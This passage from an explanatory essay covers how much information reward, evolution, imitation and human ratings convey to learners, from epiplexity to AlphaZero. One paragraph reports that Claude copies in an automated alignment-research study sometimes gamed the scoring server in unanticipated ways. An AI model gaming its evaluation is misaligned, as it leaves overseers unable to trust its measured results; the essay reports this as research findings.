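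So 208 bits can do a lot, possibly because they concern the right objective. Pretraining scores a model on every token, including names and turns of phrase that have no bearing on whether a solution works, while a reward depends only on success. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that over many attempts, useful features correlate with reward and their effects accumulate, while irrelevant features appear in good and bad attempts alike and their effects cancel out. A model that imitates a demonstration has to store both kinds of feature. The experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because the model did not write the demonstrations, and it may learn more easily from its own successful solutions.

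The other explanation is that the model already had most of the abilities it needed from pretraining, and the training only adjusted them. Twenty-six bytes can store 26 letters of text, which is far too little to explain arithmetic to someone who has never seen it. A signal this small therefore suits changes that take few bits to describe. Learning a language from nothing takes so many bits that a pass/fail reward would need an impossibly long time to supply them. The same paper's results for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics are weak evidence for this. The model's AIME score rose from 13.3% to 20% with 196 trained numbers and to 40% with all its weights trained, but the test has only 30 problems, so these scores are noisy.

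The number of bits in a feedback signal does not measure how much a model improves. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the verifier used to make the choice. Picking the best of eight trained models therefore conveys at most 3 bits, yet the best may score far above the rest. So few bits are enough because each model acquired its abilities before the choice was made.

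### One bit per generation

Natural selection also works by choosing among candidates, and biologists have tried to calculate how fast it can accumulate information. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation, defining a generation as the time a population takes to double. If half of the doubled population then dies, selection has made a one-in-two choice. Kimura built on J. B. S. Haldane's finding that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant through a population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it. Kimura recognised that this number equals the information gained (de Vladar and Barton, 2011, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*).

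Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He measures information in the observable traits of a species. For example, a population gains one bit when it changes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. If each pair has N offspring, of which two survive on average to replace their parents, the species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. This limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen, and it applies to the total across all the species' traits.

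In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction greatly raises the limit. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If G = 10,000 and every site is set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. If the fitter half become parents, they average about 5,040. Mixing the parents' genomes restores most of the variation among their offspring, so the next round of selection can gain roughly 40 sites again. Without mixing, the population soon consists of near-copies of a few fit individuals, and it gains only about one bit per generation because it depends on new mutations. The gain with mixing grows as √G, so for a genome of 100 million bits it is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

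Worden accepts this arithmetic but rejects the model behind it. He argues that the effects of genes do not just add up. If one enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions is missing, the whole chain fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He also objects that MacKay's "fit" sites are not a proper measure of information, though he concedes that his own proof is not rigorous. The review by de Vladar and Barton gives both rates, one unit per generation without sex and a square-root law with it, provided that selection removes everyone below some level of fitness. The dispute is about how closely real organisms resemble MacKay's model. Neural network training can resemble it more closely than biology does, because the evolution strategies in the previous section combine the changes from all copies instead of keeping one winner, and the effects of small enough changes on the score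 roughly add up.

Copying errors also limit how much information a biological population can keep, because they steadily destroy it. According to de Vladar and Barton, selection can maintain about 1/μ sites without sex and up to 1/μ² with it, where μ is the error rate per site. An error rate of one in a thousand would allow about a thousand sites without sex and up to a million with it. This limit does not apply to a trained model, since computers can copy a file of weights without errors.

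Measuring how much information evolution has accumulated is harder than it seems. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, begin with a simple count. Writing out a human genome takes about 700 megabytes, and selection removes changes to at least 7% of it. That gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 English books. (The rewards that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would fill about one.)

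Peck and Waxman then show that this count can be badly wrong. In a model where every site affects how every other site works, a genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change does harm. Selection now protects all 5 million sites, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all the sites still have their random starting values. They propose a better measure, but it does not give a rate per generation. The search in their example also ends early because no single change improves the genome, a reason unrelated to the number of bits in the signal.

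Even under the strict limit, a small amount of information could accompany a large change in ability. Worden's limit for the brain is less than one bit of new design information per generation. At 20 years per generation, evolution would then have added less than 100,000 bits (about 12.5 kilobytes) to the human brain's design in the past two million years. Both the brain's size and human intelligence increased greatly in that time. If Worden's disputed limit is right, selection mostly adjusted a design that mammals already had, much as the 26 bytes adjusted a pretrained model.

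### When the signal builds a learner

Little of what a person knows can have come from those bits. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares the speed of evolution with the speed of learning. A brain that makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes a single step. In most animals, all of that learning is lost at death. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Evolution's signal is reproductive success, which carries no knowledge of subjects like physics or French. Evolution only had to produce a brain that could learn them from its surroundings.

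A language model can also learn without any change to its weights, from the text in its context (everything it can read while producing an answer). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained models on a simple case of this. Each example used a new random table of the probabilities of what follows each of eight symbols. The model saw part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. To predict the sequence well, it had to estimate the hidden probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. Its final loss matched the theoretical best for a predictor that does this, even though the program that generated the data never estimated anything. Training had produced a procedure for learning, which the model then used to learn facts about each new table that its weights did not contain.

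The same division applies to an agent that works for a million tokens before it gets a reward. The reward conveys at most one bit, but the agent reads files, error messages and test results that contain far more information. Over many attempts, rewards can make the agent better at using such material without conveying its contents. The agent loses what it learned in an attempt when its context is cleared, unless that knowledge is preserved in its notes or by a developer later training on the record, roughly as culture preserves knowledge for people.

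Pope himself warns against pressing the comparison with evolution, and he wrote his essay to dispute the idea that AI systems will repeat the sudden jump culture gave humans. Evolution discarded almost everything each brain had learned, so a way to keep even a little of it made a huge difference. Gradient descent already keeps what a model learns from one step to the next, and developers use most of their compute on one large model rather than on millions of short-lived models. He therefore sees no billion-fold reserve of learning left to tap. The long attempts Ord describes have since put more in-context learning between rewards, but much of the knowledge culture gave people is already in the text that models train on.

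### Can a closed loop contain anything new?

An agent that reads error messages receives information from outside. A system that plays against itself, or trains on text it has written, seems to receive none. A theorem called the data processing inequality appears to settle the matter. Suppose that X is some data about an unknown fact W, and that a program turns X into Y without any further contact with W. Then

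$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The program may use random numbers and as much computation as it likes. Suppose a model's training text ends before an election. The model can write a million articles about the result, but training on them will bring it no closer to knowing who won.

The same reasoning seems to rule out any gain from self-play or from synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates. The rules of chess fit into a short program, and in classical information theory, whatever follows from them with certainty adds no information. Yet AlphaZero began with only the rules and a simple learning procedure, and ended with megabytes of weights that let it play extremely well. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a paradox and trace it to the theory's assumption that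 the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer knows every consequence of the rules as soon as it knows the rules, but real learners do not. Someone who has the product of two huge primes has, in the classical sense, full information about both primes, but would still learn something from being shown them.

The inequality also stops applying once the loop receives new observations of W. If a model proposes experiments and a laboratory reports the results, each result can add bits that the original data lacked. A checker that only does arithmetic adds no facts about the world, but it reveals consequences that the model had not worked out.

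Finzi and colleagues define a measure called epiplexity for what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises a total length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Epiplexity is the length in bits of the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. The first term measures the structure that a learner can find, and the second measures what still looks random to that learner. A string such as 010101... has low epiplexity because a tiny program predicts it. Coin flips also have low epiplexity, since no program does better than a very short one that treats both sides as equally likely. Epiplexity can be roughly estimated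 by training a network on the data and adding up how far the loss was above its final level at each step.

One experiment trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 applications of a fixed rule. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The starting rows were random, and the models trained on a dataset of 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, and the models soon predicted it about as well as possible. With rule 30 the loss did not fall, because the result was effectively random to the models. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as compute increased, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. The length of a closed, deterministic program therefore can't be used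 to tell whether its output contains a lot to learn or almost nothing.

A further test with rule 54 suggests that models learn structure as a shortcut when they lack the compute for the whole calculation. Models that had to predict the last row directly extracted more and more structure as compute increased, probably by learning to recognise shapes that travel along the row and collide. Other models could work through the rows in between. Above a certain amount of compute, these suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Chess players similarly rely on openings and the values of pieces because they cannot follow every line of play to the end.

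The structure a model learns may not be useful. Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of chess games, training some models to predict the final position from the moves and others to predict the moves from the final position. The second task is harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained on it were much better than the others at judging which side stood better, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results, because the theorem that data with high epiplexity exist guarantees only an amount that grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle and does not account for the resources a real training run needs to extract it. A model that trains on its own output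 can even get worse, a problem called model collapse, which a later section covers.

The distinction between structure and randomness also weakens the comparison with pretraining. Ord's 3 bits per token measure surprise, much of which training can't remove. For example, no amount of training will let a model predict a stranger's telephone number. In the web text, chess games and images that Finzi and colleagues measured, learnable structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. Pretraining therefore probably teaches far less than 3 bits per token. Its real advantage over reinforcement learning may be much smaller than a factor of a million, although nobody knows how much of the reward's single bit a model absorbs.

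Of the four readings of "limit", these arguments best support slow learning. They also give some support to the idea that training never finds certain skills, because at 0.011 bits per attempt or less, a realistic budget can run out before the signal has conveyed anything useful. They do not show that learning has to stop. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the structure a model can extract from a fixed set of data levels off as compute grows, but that estimate does not cover a loop that keeps generating new games or problems. The arguments also do not set a maximum ability, since a model's ability also depends on what it knew before the signal arrived and on what it can read or work out afterwards.

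## Whether learning from people keeps a model at human level

Language models first learn from text written by people, who also supply many of the later training signals. A model that learns by imitation has been proven to end up about as capable as the people it imitates under certain conditions, but ordinary training often breaks them. When a model learns from ratings, whether it stays at human level depends on what the raters can tell apart.

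### The imitation ceiling

Suppose the equation 3x + 7 = 22 appears many times in the training text, and 70% of the writers answer 5, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 6. The average loss on the answer splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{1}{q(y)} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p(y) is the share of writers who gave answer y, and q(y) is the probability the model gives to it. H(p) measures how unpredictable the writers' answers are, and it is the same for every model. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' shares, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The lowest possible loss is therefore 0.80, reached by a model that answers 5 only 70% of the time. A model that gave 98% to the correct answer and 1% to each wrong one would have a loss of 1.40. It would be better at algebra, but training would push it back towards the writers' error rate.

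Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version. Suppose k people answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns the resulting mixture of answers perfectly. If it then answers by drawing at random from its learned probabilities, its expected score R is the average of theirs:

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{person}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{person}_i)$$

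An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model does no better than the best person and usually does worse. A real language model can beat the average by using context, since the text before a question often shows whether a physicist or a schoolchild is writing, but this only brings it to the level of the best writers.

Roger Dearnaley argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* that making a model larger may not make it more intelligent ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement). A very large model, he writes, could portray a very average person with superhuman accuracy, but the person portrayed would still be average. The training text contains nothing by anyone with an IQ of 1,000, so the model has no such writer to copy. Dearnaley allows that the model might write in one pass the kind of text that took a group of people many drafts, and that it might extrapolate from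 writers with IQs of 80 to 160 to simulate one with an IQ of perhaps 240.

Dearnaley thinks that for models to improve further, those simulated writers would have to produce a new internet for the next model to learn from. He estimates that this would take 2.4 times as much text and 2.4 times as much computation per word, or about 5.8 times the computation needed to simulate the first internet, and that each later step would require the same kind of increase. The estimate is shaky because IQ scores rank people and do not measure how much computation a mind needs. Even if it is right, it implies slow progress above human level rather than a ceiling. Dearnaley later added that mathematics, and perhaps coding, could avoid the problem because automatic checkers provide fast and reliable feedback.

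### Text that records more than its writer knew

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8051, 83, 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, anyone with a computer can write such a line, but no known method for ordinary computers could predict the primes from their product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage that either, but he points out that the loss would still reward a model that could.

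Ordinary text has the same property to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend hours revising a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word on a first reading. Even a mistake is harder to predict than to make, because the model has to predict which mistake a particular person will make.

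This is compatible with the formula for the loss, which is lowest when the model gives the right probability to every continuation, given all the text before it. After "8051," in such a list, the right probability for "83" is close to 1, and working that out takes more skill than the writer used. Yudkowsky and Dearnaley are therefore partly describing different skills, since Yudkowsky means the skill that goes into predicting text and Dearnaley means the skill shown in the text the model produces. A model could be far better than people at prediction and still write like an average person when asked to continue an average person's text. Getting it to use its full ability might take a different prompt or further training.

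Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that the loss keeps rewarding ability above human level, but disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is provably harder than being a human. One replied that being a human has no upper limit either, because more intelligent people do it better. Another pointed out that the minimum possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach.

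That second objection matters because the reward for a rare skill can be tiny. If one token in ten million came from a list of factored numbers, and the ability to factor saved 10 bits on each of those tokens, the average loss would fall by a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates the total at about 3 bits per token. Learning the skill would still lower the loss, but training could easily end before the model acquires it.

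A model is more likely to learn a skill that helps it predict a long series of records. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Brahe never found the laws behind his data, but Johannes Kepler used it to discover that planets move in ellipses, and Kepler's work led to Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. If a model trained only on text written up to 1601 had to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal, training would strengthen whatever parts of the model could work out when Mars would appear to stop and move backwards across the sky, whether or not Brahe could have worked it out.

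The example works because Brahe's journal contained information about Mars that did not depend on his understanding of the planet. The page also cites AlphaGo, which started from human games of Go and went on to beat the best players. But AlphaGo also learned from whether it won, so its success does not show what imitation alone can achieve. The achievements of current language models cannot settle the question either, since developers train them on much more than human text.

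### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each planet's position every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

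Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law, which gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them. They trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas were nonsensical and differed across five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

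These results support the narrow claim in the Brahe example, since training produced excellent predictions. They count against the hope that good prediction brings understanding that carries over to new problems, and a note on the Brahe page acknowledges that models trained on orbits fail to apply Newtonian mechanics. The training data may explain much of the failure. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an almost perfect ellipse. Kepler's geometry predicts such an orbit as well as Newton's law does, so learning Newton's law instead would barely have lowered the loss.

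Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another cause in how the model received its data, which they describe in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which bins were close together in space. It only partly learned this, so distances were hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead trained models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors.

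They then varied how many past positions a model could see, and tested how well a linear formula could estimate various quantities from the model's internal activity. The table gives the share of each quantity's variation that the formula explained, where 1 means all of it.

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

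Models that saw many past positions learned to represent orbits as Kepler did, and models that saw few learned to represent forces. In this setting the loss was lower for Kepler's description than for Newton's, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues got a model to learn Newtonian forces by restricting it to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their test was also easier than the earlier one by Vafa and colleagues, who varied the masses. All the planets in the later test orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on a planet's position.

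Training selects for an ability only if it affects the score, as with the solver that could do quadratics. Newton's law would affect the loss if the data included planets that disturb each other's orbits, or falling objects and tides as well as planets. Human text covers all of these. It also contains Newton's explanation, so a language model can learn the law by reading about it. That would not show that the model could find a law nobody has written down.

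### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform its sources without knowing anything that they don't. Suppose three students each solve an equation correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The group is right 78% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With eleven such students, the majority is right 92% of the time.

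Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, has an effect similar to taking a vote. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer to a question is 5, and 40% of writers give that answer, while 30% answer 4 and 30% answer 6. A model that has copied these shares is right 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 90% of the time at temperature 0.1. Close to zero, it almost always answers 5. The proof of the imitation ceiling doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the model draws from its probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one teacher can be enough if that teacher's errors are random slips.

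In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. From about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, they made training sets limited to games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. They trained a model with 50 million weights on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

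At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the 1000 model's rating is given elsewhere in the paper as about 1450. Even a 450-point gain is large, since a player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score about 93% against them. The gain came mainly from a limited number of positions. The low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably because it removed occasional blunders.

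The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that in common positions, the moves in its training set varied less than those of weaker players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They warn that the experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. All three models played at about the level of an ordinary amateur, so the experiment shows how a model can surpass the players it learns from, but provides little evidence about surpassing people in general.

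Averaging lowers accuracy when people share a mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If 60% of writers make this mistake and the rest answer correctly, a model that copies them is right 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 2% of the time at temperature 0.1.

People may write more about subjects they understand, which gives a model another way to outperform them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lawyer and a cryptographer in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Suppose each is always right about their own field and right half the time about the other's. Each would then score 75% on a test split evenly between the two fields. If each writes only about their own field, a model that learns from both can score 100%, even at temperature 1. The proof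 of the imitation ceiling doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone answers the same questions.

Abreu and colleagues tested these effects on a large set of invented facts. When 100 simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% correctly, because the experts agreed on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the model was nearly always right when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

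Combining the knowledge of several experts was harder. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model has to join the two facts to say where the company's founder was born, which neither expert could do alone. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a method based on simple statistics. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills. A model that works in these ways can surpass every individual writer while staying within what people collectively know.

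### Human judgement as the signal

When people rate a model's attempts, the model doesn't need good answers to copy, but it may hit the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, because training won't favour a strategy that the raters underrate. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that this leaves an error that no amount of data or computing power can remove. A later section covers the separate problems with models trained to predict the ratings.

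Write R*(f) for the true error of a model f and R_H(f) for its error as measured by the human signal. The size of the floor is

$$\gamma_H = \inf_{f \,\in\, \arg\min R_H} \left(R^*(f) - R^*_{\text{opt}}\right)$$

γ_H is the gap between the lowest true error among the models that look best by the human signal and the lowest true error possible, R*_opt. According to the theorem, as the training data grow without limit, the model's true error stays at least γ_H above R*_opt. Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that everything the model learns about the truth comes through the human signal, that training eventually finds a model that is best by that signal, and that γ_H is greater than zero.

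The theorem depends almost entirely on the last assumption. If training ends with the model that people prefer, and that model is assumed to be at least γ_H worse than the best one, the result follows almost at once. The theorem doesn't show that human judgement has such a gap on any particular task. The gap is also different from people's error rate, and can be zero even when they make many mistakes. If raters misjudge 30% of answers at random, a model that learns from enough ratings will still find the right answers, just as a majority vote does.

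Rodriguez Dominguez gives versions of the result in six branches of mathematics, and the version for training on human preferences is wrong as stated. According to that version, a model trained on biased ratings must end up worse than the best possible model unless the bias is the same for every way of behaving. But if raters doubled every true score, the bias would vary with the answer and the best answer would still get the highest rating, so training on the ratings would find it.

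A stronger version of the argument considers cases where raters cannot tell two possibilities apart. Suppose some proofs in a field contain an error too subtle for any rater to notice. A proof would then get the same ratings whether it was sound or flawed, so more ratings would not reveal which it was. This limits a model that has nothing else to learn from. But it is a worst-case result, covering every set of facts that would fit the ratings. A model might still learn a standard from proofs that people can judge and apply it correctly to proofs that they cannot.

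The paper's experiments provide little support for the theory. On real human preferences, models had to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Models trained only on human ratings scored between 40% and 44%, and the best mixtures of human and automatic scores reached only 47%. Results below chance suggest a problem with the set-up and can't show where human supervision reaches its limit. In a test on school word problems, scores based on human judgement picked the correct solution 70% of the time. Adding a second signal raised this to 100%, but that signal was the answer key used to mark the test.

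Even so, the paper is right that other signals can remove the floor. Like the laboratory results in the previous section, they can add information that the original signal lacked. Running a program may reveal a bug that everyone who read it missed, and a proof checker may find the subtle error in the proof. The floor disappears completely if the second signal is enough to settle the question. Brahe's journal can also add such information, although a person wrote it, because it recorded something that did not depend on his judgement.

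### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers at OpenAI tested whether a student can do better than a teacher who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of human supervisors and a much larger one in place of a future superhuman model. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Next they trained the large model on those labels, errors included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

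$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, which made it less likely to copy the weaker model's mistakes. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train on human ratings.

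The student can beat its teacher because it learned much of what it needs in pretraining. The labels mainly show it which task to do, and the real task may be easier to learn than the teacher's particular errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bringing out ability than about creating it. The ceiling in the formula is what the large model can do with correct labels, and no weak teacher took it beyond that. Burns and colleagues also point out that their test may be too easy. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, while a superhuman model would have no such examples of superhuman work. A superhuman model might also be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model.

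A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on what training optimises. If training continues for too long, the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes and can lose its advantage. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

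In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI systems could find better training methods for this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap, using a student with 4 billion weights and a teacher with half a billion. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine copies, and its headline says the gains vanished in production.

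The copies could submit their methods to a server that used the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap each one recovered. So although the student learned only from a weak teacher, the copies had better feedback when searching for a training method. Choosing the best of 1,000 methods this way would convey at most 10 bits about the correct answers, but that could be enough to favour a method that suits one dataset and fails on others. Anthropic also reports that the copies sometimes gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. People supervising a superhuman model on work they cannot check would not have the correct answers needed to calculate such a score.

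## Games, programs and proofs: learning from an exact judge

A referee can score a finished game of Go without being able to play as well as the winner. The rules decide the result, so a short program can score any finished game, even one between players stronger than any human. Between 2015 and 2017, the AI company DeepMind used this automatic scoring to build a series of programs that depended less and less on human play.

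### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate strong human players. A network trained on about 30 million positions from their games learned to predict the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, and the copy came to beat the original network in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used the copy's games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position.

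In a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. One network suggested moves worth exploring, and the other helped evaluate the positions they led to. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, but its search favoured the move.

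AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It had a single network with two outputs, a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The weights started at random, so its first games were nonsense. Before each move it ran 1,600 look-aheads, and at every position along the way a look-ahead followed the move with the highest value of

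$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average predicted result of the look-aheads that have tried move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the network and that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 look-aheads, the search has tried them 60, 30 and 10 times, with average results of 0.10, 0.25 and 0. The formula gives scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.09, so the next look-ahead tries the second move, although the network gave the first a higher probability. If the second move keeps doing well, it might have 1,200 of the 1,600 look-aheads by the end, or 75%, compared with the 30% probability the network gave it.

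AlphaGo Zero chose its moves according to these counts and played both sides until the game ended. The rules then gave the result z, which was +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's. Training changed the network to lower this loss at each position:

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

The first term moves the predicted result v towards the real one. The second moves the network's probabilities p towards the shares π that the search produced, such as the 75% above. The full version also adds a small penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides a new search, which starts from better proposals and can improve on them. Since the same network plays both sides, the opponent improves at the same rate. Neither term refers to what a human would do, so the loss doesn't pull the program towards human play.

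The search also makes the feedback much richer than the game's result alone. AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games, whose results could convey at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. At roughly 200 moves a game, the same run produced about a billion sets of search counts to learn from. These counts contain the kind of learnable structure that epiplexity measures.

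AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind reported these training times and results:

| Program | Human games in training | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | about 30 million positions | several months | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | none | 3 days | beat the 2016 version 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | none | 40 days | beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor of the 2016 version, 89–11 |
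| AlphaZero, chess | none | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | none | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | none | 34 hours | beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The short training times are a misleading measure of how quickly such a program learns. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess, which would take a person playing ten a day about 12,000 years. Critics also objected that the match settings handicapped Stockfish, the leading chess program. DeepMind later played 1,000 games under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

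AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero also slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go without exploiting the symmetries of the board. The textbook adds that nobody had found good rules of thumb for programming Go by hand, so the knowledge had to come from game records or self-play.

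One of DeepMind's comparisons bears directly on the imitation ceiling. The company trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. Some of AlphaGo Zero's final strength came from search during the game. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version trained for 40 days scored 5,185 with search, while its network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the earlier AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

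### Positions that self-play did not visit

A program can be far better than any human at ordinary Go and still lose to a weak player that exploits its flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that had learned mainly by self-play. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they did not play Go well.
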